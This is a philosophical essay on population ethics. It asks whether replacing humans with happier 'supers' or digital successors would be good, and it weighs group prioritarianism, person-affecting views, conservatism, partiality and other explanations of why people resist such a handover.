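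Suppose that all the universe's resources support 100 humans, and that each swap replaces one human with 10 supers. After k swaps, the population is Pₖ, with 100 − k humans and 10k supers. Each Pₖ is a different population that the future could contain, so nobody dies in these swaps. By Beneficent Replacement, P₁ is better than P₀, P₂ is better than P₁, and so on up to P₁₀₀, which has 1,000 supers and no humans. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. So P₁₀₀ is better than every population in the sequence that includes humans.

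The table shows the value of four of these populations, counting a human's well-being as 1 and a super's as 100. Prioritarians give more weight to the well-being of people who have less of it, which is calculated here by taking the square root of each person's well-being before adding. The capped version counts each person's well-being only up to the human level.

| Theory | 100 humans | 99 humans, 10 supers | 1 human, 990 supers | 1,000 supers |
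|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 100 | 1,099 | 99,001 | 100,000 |
| Average well-being | 1 | 10.1 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Prioritarian (square root) | 100 | 199 | 9,901 | 10,000 |
| Prioritarian (capped) | 100 | 109 | 991 | 1,000 |

Every theory in the table accepts every swap. Variable value theories do too, because each swap raises both the size of the population and its average well-being. *Population Ethics* describes these theories as close to the total view for small populations and to the average view for large ones. Critical-level theories subtract a fixed amount, c, from each person's well-being before adding. A swap then changes the total by 999 − 9c, so these theories reject it only if c is above 111. But if c were that high, even a super's life would make the world worse, and, as Hong points out, the theory would favour extinction.

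Two principles explain most of this agreement. They come from Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), in which MacAskill presents a theory he is developing with Christian Tarsney. Under the Pareto principle, one world is better than another if the same people exist in both, some are better off in the first, and nobody is worse off. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of well-being.

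Forethought uses the principles to show that a world of identical copies of the best life beats an equally large world of varied and slightly less happy lives. The same principles support Hong's swaps. Pareto implies that raising one human's well-being to 100 improves any population. Anonymity implies that the result is exactly as good as a population with a super in that human's place. The swap then adds nine more supers, so it is an improvement overall unless adding them makes things worse. A welfarist who wants to stop the sequence therefore has to reject Pareto or Anonymity, or say that adding very happy people can make a world worse.

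### Person-affecting views

Person-affecting views reject Anonymity because they consider which people exist as well as how well off they are. On a strong person-affecting view, one world can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Hong assumes that existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing. On that assumption, a swap isn't an improvement, since none of the ten supers would otherwise have existed.

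The two populations can't be equally good either. Suppose P₁ includes a super called Siri, who doesn't exist in P₀, and let P₁⁺ be the same as P₁ except that Siri is 100 times happier. P₁⁺ is better than P₁, because it is better for Siri and worse for nobody. If P₁ were exactly as good as P₀, P₁⁺ would be better than P₀. But this is impossible on a strong view, because nobody is better off in P₁⁺ than in P₀. On such a view, P₀ and P₁ must therefore be incomparable, along with a great many other pairs of populations. This stops the sequence, but it also means the world without humans isn't worse than the mixed ones.

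Strong views also have implausible implications for climate policy. If burning coal benefits people alive now and changes who exists in 2200, a strong view implies that burning it is no worse than not burning it, even if the people who live in 2200 are much less happy than those who would otherwise have lived.

Weak person-affecting views avoid this by treating benefits to particular people as one consideration among several. Total well-being can then count against burning the coal, but it also counts in favour of supers in the same way. On a weak view, a swap can fail to improve the world in one important respect yet still improve it overall.

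Even a strong person-affecting view gives humans little protection once digital minds exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that more hardware could let an existing mind run faster and so get more experience out of each year. Resources spent this way benefit someone who already exists, so the benefit counts on a person-affecting view. If we add up the gains and losses of all existing minds, human and digital, the humans could lose nearly everything.

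### Group prioritarianism

Hong's own theory also rejects Anonymity, but by considering which group each person belongs to. He begins with cases in which people seem to care about the well-being of groups. In one, a nature preserve would give 100 polar bears 5 units of well-being each per year, while a shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 people 1 extra unit each. The mall produces twice as much well-being, but many people would keep the bears. One could explain this by saying that biodiversity has final value, but Hong suggests that well-being does more good when it goes to a worse-off group.

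If wₛ is the total well-being of the supers and wₕ that of the humans, the value of the outcome is

O = g(wₛ) + g(wₕ).

The function g is concave, so each extra unit of well-being adds less value the more the group already has. An ordinary prioritarian applies such a function to each individual, so ten new supers always add more value than one human. Hong applies it to whole groups, so when the supers as a group already have a great deal of well-being, ten more of them may add less value than one human.

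Suppose that supers get s per cent of all resources and humans get h per cent, and that supers turn resources into well-being 1,000 times as efficiently. Measure well-being so that wₕ = h and wₛ = 1,000s. If g is the square root, we have to maximise √(1,000s) + √h, with s + h = 100. At the best split, moving a little from one group to the other makes no difference, so

√1,000 / (2√s) = 1 / (2√h).

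This gives s = 1,000h, and so h = 100/1,001. Humans get about 0.1% of the resources.

If g is the natural logarithm, humans and supers each get 50%. Since ln(1,000s) = ln 1,000 + ln s, the supers' efficiency adds only a constant, and the best split is the one that maximises ln s + ln h. It would be the same if supers were a million times as efficient. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a world where humans had died out would be infinitely bad, and even the tiniest risk of it would outweigh everything else. Using ln(1 + w) instead avoids this and leaves humans with 49.5%.

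The human share therefore depends heavily on g, and Hong gives no argument for choosing one function over another. The table shows the human share for several functions, still assuming that supers are 1,000 times as efficient as humans.

| g(w) | Best human share of resources |
|---|---|
| w^0.9 | one part in 10²⁷ |
| w^0.75 | one part in a billion |
| √w | 0.1% |
| w^0.25 | 9% |
| ln w | 50% |

With the square root, complete replacement is only slightly worse than the best split. Giving everything to the supers yields a value of 316.23, compared with 316.39 for the best split, a difference of 0.05%. If keeping humans added more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing everything, complete replacement would be better on average.

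The square root doesn't rule out complete replacement even in Hong's own sequence of 100 humans. The best split would give humans 0.1% of the resources, which here would support only a tenth of a person. Replacing the last human raises the value from 315.6 to 316.2, so on this version of the theory, no swap in the sequence makes things worse. The last swap lowers the value only if the sequence starts with at least 251 humans. However, Hong calls 100 "a slight underestimate", and if the resources could support eight billion people, the best split would keep about eight million.

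### What counts as a group

Hong's theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every person is a separate group, and something like total utilitarianism if everyone belongs to one group. Both accept replacement, so Hong's theory can reject it only if humans and supers are separate groups.

Hong suggests that a feature divides people into groups that matter if it helps to explain large differences in well-being. Being a super clearly qualifies, unlike having a surname that begins with K. He doesn't make this a requirement, since Cantonese speakers in China seem to be a group that matters even if they are about as well off as everyone else. He also considers someone who claims priority because he is the only person with exactly his level of well-being. Hong answers that we obviously don't think such a person deserves any priority, so this isn't a group that matters.

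In general, Hong thinks we can't identify the right groups without consulting our judgments about which distributions are better. He compares this to David Lewis's theory of what would have happened if things had been different. On Lewis's theory, the answer depends on what happens in the most similar possible worlds, and we work out which worlds count as similar partly from the "what if" claims we already believe. This is a reasonable way to build a theory, but it means the welfare-based theory can't give much independent support to keeping humans, because a reader who sees nothing wrong with complete replacement has no reason to treat humans as a separate group.

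The number of groups matters as much as g. Humans speak about 7,000 languages. If the speakers of each language count as one group and the supers are a single group, then under the square root, humans get 87.5% of all resources (7,000/8,000). If the supers also form 7,000 groups, the human share is back to 0.1%.

### Creating new groups

Because g is concave, splitting a group can raise the total value. Suppose a population has 1,000 units of well-being, and its members begin to oppress bald people, who make up half of it. The bald people now have 490 units and the others 500. If g is the square root, the total value rises from 31.6 to 44.5, although some people are worse off and nobody is better off.

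Hong finds this ridiculous and avoids it by adopting the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, under which populations that contain different groups are incomparable. Oppression then can't make the world better by creating a group, but it can't make the world worse that way either, which Hong admits is unsavoury. He considers a weaker principle that also counts total well-being, but under it the supers' enormous well-being might outweigh the loss of humanity.

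The strong principle also limits what the theory implies about the handover. In one possible history, humans continue and never build supers. In a second, humans and supers live side by side. In a third, supers replace humans. All three contain the human group, because humans already exist, but only the last two contain supers. Hong can therefore say that the third history is worse than the second, but not that it is worse than the first. If people had to choose between never building supers and handing the world over to them completely, perhaps because sharing it would be too unstable, group prioritarianism would not favour either choice.

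Someone could also revise the sequence so that each human is replaced by ten supers who form a new group. Each step is then incomparable with the one before, and the theory no longer implies that the last population is worse than the first. Hong replies that we couldn't really make so many groups, because we would have to treat each one completely differently. This reply may underestimate how varied digital minds could be. Shulman and Bostrom expect some of them to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's.

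### Past well-being

On Hong's theory, how well off a group was long ago can affect how much good a benefit does now. He imagines giving a chocolate bar to either Asim, who is Egyptian, or Brandon, who is not. The two are equally well off, but if ancient Egypt had a golden age, giving the bar to Brandon does more good. Parfit thought it absurd that, on the average view, we would have to study ancient Egypt before deciding whether to have children. Hong considers his theory's sensitivity to history an advantage, because it explains why people might owe reparations to a group that is no longer poor.

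But this could count against humans, since we have a past and the supers don't. With the square root and supers 1,000 times as efficient, the best share for future humans falls to zero if humanity has already had more than a thousandth of the well-being that all future resources could give it. Our past well-being is far too small for this if the future lasts the billion years Parfit had in mind. But if the resources would support only ten billion people at a time for another 100,000 years, about 12.5 trillion people could live, at 80 years each. Roughly 100 billion people have lived already. Even if their lives were a quarter as good, they have had 0.2% of the well-being the future could provide, so complete replacement would be best according to the theory.

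Hong worries more about a case he calls Neglect the Masses, in which a few royals are fabulously well off and an enormous population has lives barely worth living. If the masses have more well-being in total, a sufficiently concave g implies that creating one more royal with an okay life does more good than doubling the well-being of everyone in the masses. The problem is smaller than it seems because it doesn't arise with either function Hong uses in his calculations. With the logarithm, doubling any group's well-being adds about 0.69, and adding one okay life to the royals adds far less. With the square root, doubling the masses' well-being adds even more than doubling the royals' would, because the masses' total is larger.

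### Whether a small share is enough

Hong assumes that sacrificing all of humanity to a utility monster would be wrong, but the square-root version of his theory would require sacrificing 99.9% of humanity. If supers appeared tomorrow and could use everything on Earth, the best outcome would leave enough for about eight million people, and Hong assumes that we should always bring about the best outcome. This result would presumably not satisfy people who share Nozick's reaction.

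Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would instead give humans 0.01% of the universe. It is about 99.99% as good by a total utilitarian's standards as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom guess that by ordinary human standards it may be over 90% as good as giving humans everything, because there would be so much wealth to share. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, quotes an earlier proposal by Bostrom to turn almost everything within reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and to set aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals. That would leave us about one galaxy in a hundred billion.

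Hong finds it striking that his theory also gives humans 0.01% if supers are 10,000 times as efficient. The match means little, because he chose both the square root and the efficiency. If supers were 100 billion times as efficient, the same formula would give humans roughly the Milky Way.

The reasons for the two proposals also differ. Shulman and Bostrom offer a compromise between people who disagree, or for people who are unsure which moral view is right. A total utilitarian could accept it without thinking that the human share makes the world better. Hong's theory implies that the share does make the world better. Shiller's suggestion of a token human population has the same implication if preserving a species has some value. AI Frontiers argues that leaving humans a sliver shows how little utilitarians care about them. Someone could make the same complaint about the square-root version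 of Hong's theory, but it would be much less fair to the logarithmic version.

### Is the theory species-neutral?

Hong's formula has no term for being human. If raccoon people were the inefficient group and humans were the supers, it would reserve 0.1% of the resources for the raccoon people. It would also protect some humans from being completely replaced by others. Suppose the happy islanders, whose descendants stood to inherit the Earth, get 20 times as much well-being as everyone else from the same resources. The square root would leave everyone else 1/21 of the resources, or nearly 5%. So the theory can't support the claim that a human future is better because it is human.

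The theory could still conflict with species-neutrality, depending on how we divide people into groups. If the groups differ in their capacity for well-being, culture or history, those differences are all part of w, and the theory is species-neutral. Hong's examples mostly fit this. For example, he thinks humans should count as a separate group among AIs that are no happier than we are, and should have human schools and planets humans can live on. An AI with a human culture and a body like ours would need the same things.

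If species membership is enough to make a group, the theory is not species-neutral. Under the formula, a population of one species with 1,000 units of well-being has a value of 31.6. If half of the same lives had belonged to a second species, the value would be 44.7, though nothing about anyone's life would have changed. The Strong Group-Affecting Principle would make the two populations incomparable, whereas species-neutrality requires them to be equally good.

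### Variety of lives

MacAskill's Saturation View gives a welfarist another way to resist complete replacement. It sorts experiences into types by what they are like, with similar types close together, like neighbouring shades on a colour wheel. Each happy experience adds value at its own type and at nearby types. The more value a type already has, the less each further experience adds to it, up to a limit. In a simplified version with nine types, endless copies of one happy experience can never be worth more than 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

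On this view, a universe full of identical supers could be worse than one that also has humans in it. But the supers could differ from one another, and some could have experiences like ours. A digital mind that fell in love, told jokes and worried about its children would have much the same kinds of experience as a human who did. The view therefore gives us a reason to preserve human kinds of experience, whoever has them, which is compatible with species-neutrality.

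This view also applies mainly to enormous populations. Forethought suggests that copies lose little value until there are astronomically many of them. With fewer copies, the view is close to the total view and would imply that every swap in Hong's sequence is acceptable.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the view violates Pareto, because turning a world of identical excellent lives into a varied one may require making somebody worse off without making anybody better off. In a reply to critics in *The Saturation View*, MacAskill accepts this and points out that anyone who thinks art or nature has value of its own must also reject strict Pareto. Hong's theory satisfies Pareto, at least when the groups stay the same, because benefiting someone at nobody's expense always raises a group's total.

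MacAskill also says that if the view is right, a future with many kinds of joyful human lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, because it would lack AI-like or alien forms of life. A welfarist who wants to keep humans for the sake of variety therefore has a similar reason to create minds very unlike ours.

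## Explanations of the verdicts that favour humans

Many people seem to react to the four cases in roughly the same way. They don't mind that another intelligent species might have evolved instead of us. They would fight aliens who came to remove us. A voluntary handover to happier minds makes them uneasy, although it hurts nobody. Few of them mind that Neanderthals might have outlasted us in prehistory, but they are less sure about a later displacement. Others react differently. Shiller, for example, welcomes the handover, and some people would regret any world without humans.

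People who oppose the aliens and feel uneasy about the handover don't think the world would have been worse if the raccoon people had evolved instead of us. An explanation of the whole pattern has to give a reason against ending humanity that doesn't also imply it would have been bad if humanity had never existed. The simplest explanation, that a good life adds more to the world when a human lives it, would account for the first two verdicts but not the third.

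### Rights and consent

The rights of living people meet that condition, since nobody would have had them if humans had never existed. These rights are also enough to explain the opposition to the aliens. But everyone agrees to the handover, so people who cared only about rights would find nothing wrong with it.

The consent may be less complete than it looks. If each generation is half the size of the one before, eight billion people dwindle to about 240 after 25 generations. A girl born then may want a choice of husbands and many other children nearby, but people who died centuries earlier have made that impossible. Her complaint would be reasonable, but humanity could largely avoid it by having no more children from a certain date, so that nobody grew up in a tiny remnant. Most people would probably find this sudden version worse than the gradual one, which suggests that doubts about consent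 aren't the main source of their unease.

### The final value of humanity

Frick contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to survive. One is that more happy people would live. The other, which he defends, is that humanity has final value, and that the right response to that value is to sustain humanity.

The two reasons lead to different verdicts when the number of people is fixed. Suppose a trillion people could live either all at once or ten billion at a time over a hundred generations. If only the number of happy lives mattered, the two histories would be equally good. Frick can prefer the longer one, because he holds that people can cherish and protect a valuable thing without wanting more things of the same kind.

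Finneron-Burns objects that this works better for monuments than for people. We can want the Great Sphinx of Giza to last without wanting a second Sphinx. But humans die, so humanity, like her forest, lasts only if new members replace the old ones. If the value Frick has in mind belongs to individual humans, respecting it doesn't require anyone to create more of them, so his view permits extinction, though he has told her he doesn't intend that. If the value belongs to something greater than individual humans, he seems to need to explain how that thing could continue without new humans.

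The best reply is to accept the comparison with a forest. The value of an old wood gives a forester a reason to plant saplings in its gaps, but no reason to plant the next field as well. Similarly, if a flourishing humanity needs at least *m* people in each generation, its final value gives us a reason to have *m* people but no reason to have 2*m*. Frick can therefore agree that humanity's value gives us a reason to create some people, and he has to deny only that it gives us a reason to create ever more.

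One problem with this reply is that what is good for humanity may be bad for individual people. Finneron-Burns points out that we could make people better off in ways that shorten humanity's lifespan, or lengthen its lifespan by making people worse off. If nobody in the last generations wanted children, humanity's final value would still be a reason to have them. That reason might explain some of the unease about the handover, but it could be far too weak to override people's choices about having a family.

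It is less clear what gives humanity this value. Frick mentions its "unique capacities for complex language use and rational thought", its moral sensitivity, its art and science, and its sense of history. The raccoon people and the successors in the handover case have these capacities too. If the value lies in the capacities, the handover loses none of it, and the unease remains unexplained. If the value lies in being human, the raccoon people's world lacks it and should seem worse than ours.

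In a paper summarised by Queen's University, Owen Clifton raises a further problem for the appeal to capacities. Many critics of utilitarianism say that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people. Clifton argues that we likewise have reason to make people rational but no reason to create rational people. If he is right, someone who rejects the utilitarian argument for keeping humanity going can't simply replace happiness with rationality in that argument.

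Appealing to humanity's uniqueness raises another problem. Finneron-Burns suggests that the Sphinx may be so valuable because there is only one. If humanity's value also depends on rarity, human extinction would become less bad once astronomers discovered the raccoon people on another planet. Someone might accept this, but then humanity would begin to lose its value as soon as it built its successors, while every human was still alive.

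Frick could instead say that humanity is valuable because of its capacities, but that the value belongs to humanity, not to its capacities. A cathedral is valuable partly because of its design, but a second building with the same design would be a different cathedral. On this view, the raccoon people would have been a different valuable thing, just as good as humanity, so it makes sense to be calm about the evolved-instead case. In the handover, one valuable thing ends and another begins. This view comes closer to matching the pattern of verdicts, but it doesn't yet explain why anyone should regret the exchange if the new thing is better.

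### Keeping what exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen tried to explain that regret in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), which defends conservatism about existing value. He thinks that people who care only about how much value a thing contains treat the thing itself as dispensable.

*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) describes two kinds of value that Cohen appeals to. A thing has particular value as the valuable thing it is, regardless of who is looking at it. Cohen's view implies that Michelangelo should have kept his *David* even if he could have destroyed it and used the rare material to carve a more beautiful *Eve*. A thing has personal value because of its relation to someone, as a wedding dress has for the woman who wore it. Cohen thinks that human beings have both, because they exhibit a certain form of value and also because "they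 are us".

Particular value fits the pattern well, because the handover replaces an existing humanity, whereas if humans had never existed there would have been none to keep. Suppose that a human future is worth 10, a successor future is worth 12, and replacing a valuable thing subtracts 5 from the total. The handover then yields 12 − 5 = 7, which is less than 10. If the successor future were worth 20, the handover would yield 15 and be an improvement. Cohen accepts that a large enough gain can outweigh the bias, but he thinks we should still lament what we have lost. We would therefore expect people to feel uneasy about the handover, since refusing it outright would need a stronger reason.

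Every replacement subtracts 5, including one that restores the original. If humans gave way to the successors and later replaced them, the result would be worth 10 − 5 − 5 = 0, while leaving the successors in place would be worth 7. This also explains why it need not be hypocritical to think that the Neanderthals' disappearance was a loss and still see no reason for us to make way for a revived Neanderthal population.

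Cohen's bias might also be a reason for action that doesn't affect how good the outcome is. People would then have a reason to refuse a handover even if it made the world better, and the 5 would measure the strength of that reason.

Pugh and colleagues point out that it is hard to say what already exists to be kept. Future humans don't exist yet, and humanity in the abstract may be nothing more than particular humans. Everyone alive now lives out a full life in the handover, so it can seem that people destroy nothing. Cohen's favourite example, All Souls College in Oxford, suggests an answer. The college has existed since 1438 and has outlived nearly all its fellows. If it elected no more fellows and the last one died in comfort, the college would be gone even though nobody had harmed any of the fellows.

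The example also shows how much change the view allows. Cohen wants All Souls to keep its identity, but he doesn't object to every change. Pugh and colleagues observe that replacing quills with computers didn't threaten the college's identity, whereas turning the chapel into a gym would, even if it were done gradually. They also distinguish replacing something from improving it. A man who leaves his wife for someone more charming is disloyal, but a woman who helps her husband overcome his envy is not. So a conservative may accept improving humans and still object to replacing them with better successors. Shiller prefers successors partly because they would be easier to make than better humans, which a conservative would consider a poor reason.

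Some philosophers doubt that mere existence is what matters. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo has just finished *Eve*, without destroying *David*, and immediately thinks of an even better statue he could make from the same material. Destroying the new *Eve* seems much less objectionable than destroying *David*, because nobody has yet lived with *Eve* or admired it. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can explain many of Cohen's cases by giving final value to historically significant things. If history is what matters, we should mind Neanderthals displacing us now more than Neanderthals outlasting a *Homo sapiens* that had built nothing, and people do seem to react that way.

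Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, explains conservatism by the pain of losing things that have become part of our lives. This is plausible for wedding dresses but harder to defend for the handover. If pain were the only reason to object, a drug that made everyone indifferent to humanity's future would remove the objection, yet the drug seems more like part of what is wrong.

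*Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2022) argues that what it calls object-affecting conservatism avoids the problems of views that rely on existence or on people's attitudes. The name suggests a parallel with person-affecting views. Destroying *David* would be bad for *David*, but never carving *Eve* wouldn't be bad for anything. Applying this to species would yield both halves of the pattern, since a humanity that never existed can't suffer a loss.

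### Partiality to one's own

When Cohen says that humans "are us", he gives humans an agent-relative reason, one that the aliens don't share. Williams's loyalty to humanity is also an agent-relative reason.

*On the love for humanity and future generations* (2025) uses reactions to a series of imagined futures to argue that we care directly about humanity's survival and flourishing, and that this care deserves to be called love. If so, people have a reason to resist the aliens and refuse the handover, even if they accept that the successors would make a better world.

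Partiality explains less well why people are calm about the case in which raccoon people evolved instead of humans. By Wallace's reasoning, a man who loves his daughter should prefer our history to the raccoon people's, because she never exists in theirs. He can still say that their history would have been no worse, as a parent can admit that other people's children are just as wonderful as their own. So partiality predicts calm only when people judge outcomes and set their own attachments aside.

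It is also hard to say whom this partiality favours. A descendant ten generations from now will have inherited, on average, about a thousandth of their DNA from any one of us. If family ties were the reason to prefer human successors, that reason would almost disappear within a few centuries. Crocker (2021) would care about the flourishing of people many centuries from now almost as much if none of them were his descendants, and he thinks the successors who matter to us need not be connected to us by procreation. On that view, partiality might even favour successors who carried on our culture.

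### Projects that need a future

In the lectures that became *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler imagines that you will live to a normal age but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. In another scenario, nobody dies early, but everyone has become infertile. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* describes how someone who expected such an end might lose confidence in many activities, and perhaps even the taste for simple pleasures. A researcher might see little point in starting on a cure that would take forty years.

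Much of what we value now therefore seems to depend on people who don't yet exist. In *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) sorts our reasons to care about them into reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity. All four depend on attachments we already have. They don't apply to a history in which we never formed any, so Scheffler's view predicts that we would be calm about the raccoon people.

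The infertility scenario is similar to a handover, but without successors. Whether adding successors would relieve the despair depends on a person's project. A mathematician might be content if the successors went on proving theorems. A cancer researcher would have no patients, but might not mind if the reason was that nobody had cancer. Someone who had spent her life collecting folk songs would care whether the successors sang. If the despair remained, Shiller could no longer describe the burden on the last humans as comparatively low.

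Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, disagrees with Scheffler about why the future gives our lives meaning. Scheffler's main explanation is that we contribute to the well-being of later people, while Metz's is that we are attached to humanity. The handover would end humanity, but we could still contribute to the well-being of our artificial successors, perhaps far more than to our grandchildren's, since we would have designed them. Someone who still felt that the handover made her work pointless would be reacting as Metz expects.

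### Debts to the dead

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard deny that unanimous consent among the living would make extinction acceptable. People in the past gave their lives, health and livelihoods for the good of posterity. Choosing to die out, they argue, would make those sacrifices less worthwhile, which would wrong the people who made them.

This is one of the few arguments on which the handover wrongs someone, namely the dead who made sacrifices for humanity. It also predicts that people will be calm about the evolved-instead case, because nobody made sacrifices for a humanity that never existed. But its verdict on the handover depends on what the dead wanted. A nurse who died fighting an epidemic so that others could live in health might consider her sacrifice very worthwhile if it led to a civilisation of healthy, happy machines. A man who died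 defending his village so that his people would survive might feel that such a civilisation did not achieve what he died for. If our duty is to get as much good as possible out of earlier sacrifices, that duty could even require the handover.

Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, makes two criticisms of the argument. First, realising the benefits of a sacrifice can mean different things. Suppose a woman dies building a dam, which then protects her town for three hundred years. The town may already have realised the benefits, or it may need to keep living behind the dam for as long as it can to realise them. Second, the argument assumes, without support, that coming into existence is an important benefit to those who do. Without that assumption, it is harder to say what good the dead fail to do for people who are never born.

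### Unfinished business

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, is also sceptical about debts to the past but thinks the past matters in another way. He develops a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who felt it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped while some of its long-term endeavours were incomplete.

Knutzen distinguishes perpetuation-value, which a thing has when it is worth continuing, from progress-value, which it has when it is worth completing. Science has an end point, the systematic understanding of nature, even if nobody ever reaches it, while art has no obvious one. He compares a project like science to a relay race so long that the early runners die before the finish but still share in the win.

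A goal gives us a reason to survive only if it is worthwhile, so finishing a pointless task is not a reason. According to Knutzen, achieving justice is not a reason to survive either. Making sure that everyone has enough to eat, for example, is urgent if people exist, but it gives us no reason to ensure that they exist. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might give us a reason to survive.

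Knutzen argues that people value understanding nature and find meaning in taking part in science. This is meant to answer the worry that progress for its own sake is like a chain of lights, held by people across a continent, whose beautiful pattern is visible only from space, where nobody will ever see it. The answer seems right, but it implies that unconscious successors who completed physics would have made something very like the chain of lights.

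The appeal to unfinished projects explains the first verdict well. If humans had never begun any long projects, there would be none to abandon, and Knutzen accepts that his reason for avoiding extinction would not apply. The raccoon people would have had projects of their own. If Neanderthals had outlasted us in prehistory, few long human projects would have been interrupted, as far as anyone knows.

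The handover is harder, since conscious successors might finish our projects much better than we could. Knutzen says that the value doesn't depend on which particular people continue the work, though he has humans in mind. If the aim is only that somebody should understand nature, the handover could be the quickest way to achieve it. Someone who objects must think that the successors don't belong to the group whose project it is. A climber who turns back below the summit hasn't finished the climb just because a helicopter lands someone else there. The case looks different if she gives her notes and rope to a younger climber she has trained.

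The argument also applies only while humans have worthwhile projects left to finish. Anyone who would still feel uneasy about the handover after humans had completed them all must have another reason.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the explanations. "Projects" covers both Scheffler's argument and Knutzen's, which agree on most cases. In the aliens column, the aliens settle on the Earth afterwards and live good lives.

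| Explanation | Another species evolves instead | Neanderthals outlast or displace us | Aliens remove us | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The pattern to explain* | *Calm* | *Calm about prehistory, less sure about later* | *Opposed* | *Uneasy* |
| Being human adds value | Worse | Worse | Worse, unless the aliens are much happier | Worse, unless the successors are much happier |
| Rights and consent | No objection | Objection only to force | Wrong | No objection |
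| Final value of the capacities | No loss | No loss | No lasting loss | No loss |
| Conservatism about existing value | No loss | Small loss in prehistory if history matters, greater later | Loss | Loss, which a large gain could outweigh |
| Partiality | Personal preference for our history | Reason to resist | Reason to resist | Reason to refuse |
| Projects | No loss | Little loss in prehistory; later, depends on whether Neanderthals continue our projects | Loss, unless the aliens continue them | Depends on whether the successors continue them |
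| Debts to the past | None to betray | Few in prehistory, many later | The aliens owe our dead nothing | Wrong, unless the successors make the sacrifices worthwhile |

Conservatism is the best single explanation, but most people presumably have more than one reason. Rights and conservatism together explain the verdicts better than either alone, because they also explain why people object more strongly to the aliens than to the handover. The aliens violate rights and destroy something valuable. The handover involves the same loss without the rights violation, so opposition weakens to unease. Rights and projects together do almost as well, and if they are the explanation, the unease should fade as the successors take up more of what we were doing.

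All these explanations are compatible with species-neutrality except the claim that being human adds value and possibly group prioritarianism, depending on how it sorts people into groups. Fitting the pattern of verdicts doesn't show that an explanation is correct, or that the people who react this way have it in mind. Changing who replaces whom in the thought experiments tests the explanations further.

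### An illustration with the roles reversed

In one thought experiment, human explorers find a planet where a billion intelligent creatures, like talking tortoises, live contented lives. The humans could put a harmless contraceptive in the water. The tortoise people would live out their lives in comfort, never learning why they had no young, and happier humans would then settle the planet. In a second version, the humans explain the plan, and the tortoise people freely agree to it.

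| Explanation | Does it give humans a reason to leave the tortoise people in place? | Does it give the tortoise people a reason to carry on? |
|---|---|---|
| Being human adds value | No, it favours replacing them | No |
| Rights and consent | Yes in the secret version, no if they agree | No |
| Final value of the capacities | No, since the settlers have them too | No, for the same reason |
| Particular value | Yes | Yes |
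| Partiality and personal value | No, it slightly favours human settlers | Yes |
| Dependence of present projects on the future | Only out of concern for the tortoise people | Yes |
| Debts to the past | No, the dead made no sacrifices for us | Yes |
| Unfinished business | Yes, unless the settlers would finish it | Yes, with the same exception |

Particular value protects the tortoise people just as it protects us. Pugh and colleagues note that if our nature had been very different, that other nature would have been the valuable one. With the earlier numbers, the tortoise people's future is worth 10, the human settlers' future is worth 12, and replacement involves a loss of 5, so the tortoise people should stay. A conservative who counts the same loss for replacing either species rejects replaceability and remains neutral between species, but would abandon that neutrality by counting the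 loss only for humans.

Unfinished projects also give no special reason to favour humans. The tortoise people may have spent nine centuries on a theory of the tides that is only half finished, which gives anyone who cares about such projects a reason to let them finish. Rights protect the tortoise people as fully as they protect us, but only while the tortoise people refuse to be replaced.

Partiality is the same principle for everyone, but it gives humans a reason to prefer human settlers and the tortoise people a reason to prefer their own young. Neither reason makes either future impersonally better. Debts to the past work similarly, because the tortoise people owe something to their dead and we owe those dead nothing.

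A reader can use the second version to test which of these reasons is hers. If the tortoise people's agreement removes all her discomfort, but humanity's agreement to the handover doesn't, she isn't a consistent conservative. She may be partial to humans or think they are worth more. To tell these apart, she can imagine that one old tortoise changes his mind and argues that his people should carry on. If she is only partial, she can think he is as entitled to his view as she is to hers. If she thinks humans are worth more, she has to say he has overestimated the value of his people's future.

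The illustration's resemblance to the history of colonisation may make readers more protective of the tortoise people than they would otherwise be. The agreement in the second version removes some of this resemblance, though colonists also made agreements.

### Placing humans first

Someone can instead give up the first verdict and say that the raccoon people's world would have been worse than ours. This position is more coherent than its critics sometimes allow, because it applies one principle to every case. It can also explain why people feel calm about that world. If humans had never existed, nobody would have been there to miss them, so the loss is easy to overlook.

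Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, comes close to this position in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*. He thinks that humanness is a moral quality over and above happiness, and that keeping humanity human should be as central to our plans as preventing its extinction. He asks readers to visit Pompeii, where the plaster casts of the dead still seem to shelter one another, and to feel what connects those people to us. He proposes judging any imagined future by a Shakespeare Test, namely whether its civilisation still reflects something of Shakespeare's work and can still appreciate it.

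Three of the four futures he describes fail badly. In one, parents have selected their children's genes for success and produced arrogant superhumans. In another, unconscious machines have replaced us. In a third, human minds have merged into one, with no individuals left. These are good reasons for alarm, but they all concern the lives in those futures, so someone who is neutral between species can share them. His other example, *Brave New World*, shows this most clearly, because the people in it are human but Hoel thinks they lack human relationships and human ways of living. The raccoon people, who have jealous lovers and quarrelling heirs, might enjoy *Othello* much more than the people in that novel would.

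Hoel also says we can't make moral judgments about truly inhuman societies, because our ethics doesn't apply to them. If that is right, we can't judge that they would be worse than ours. He would do better to rely on his claim that humanness has value of its own.

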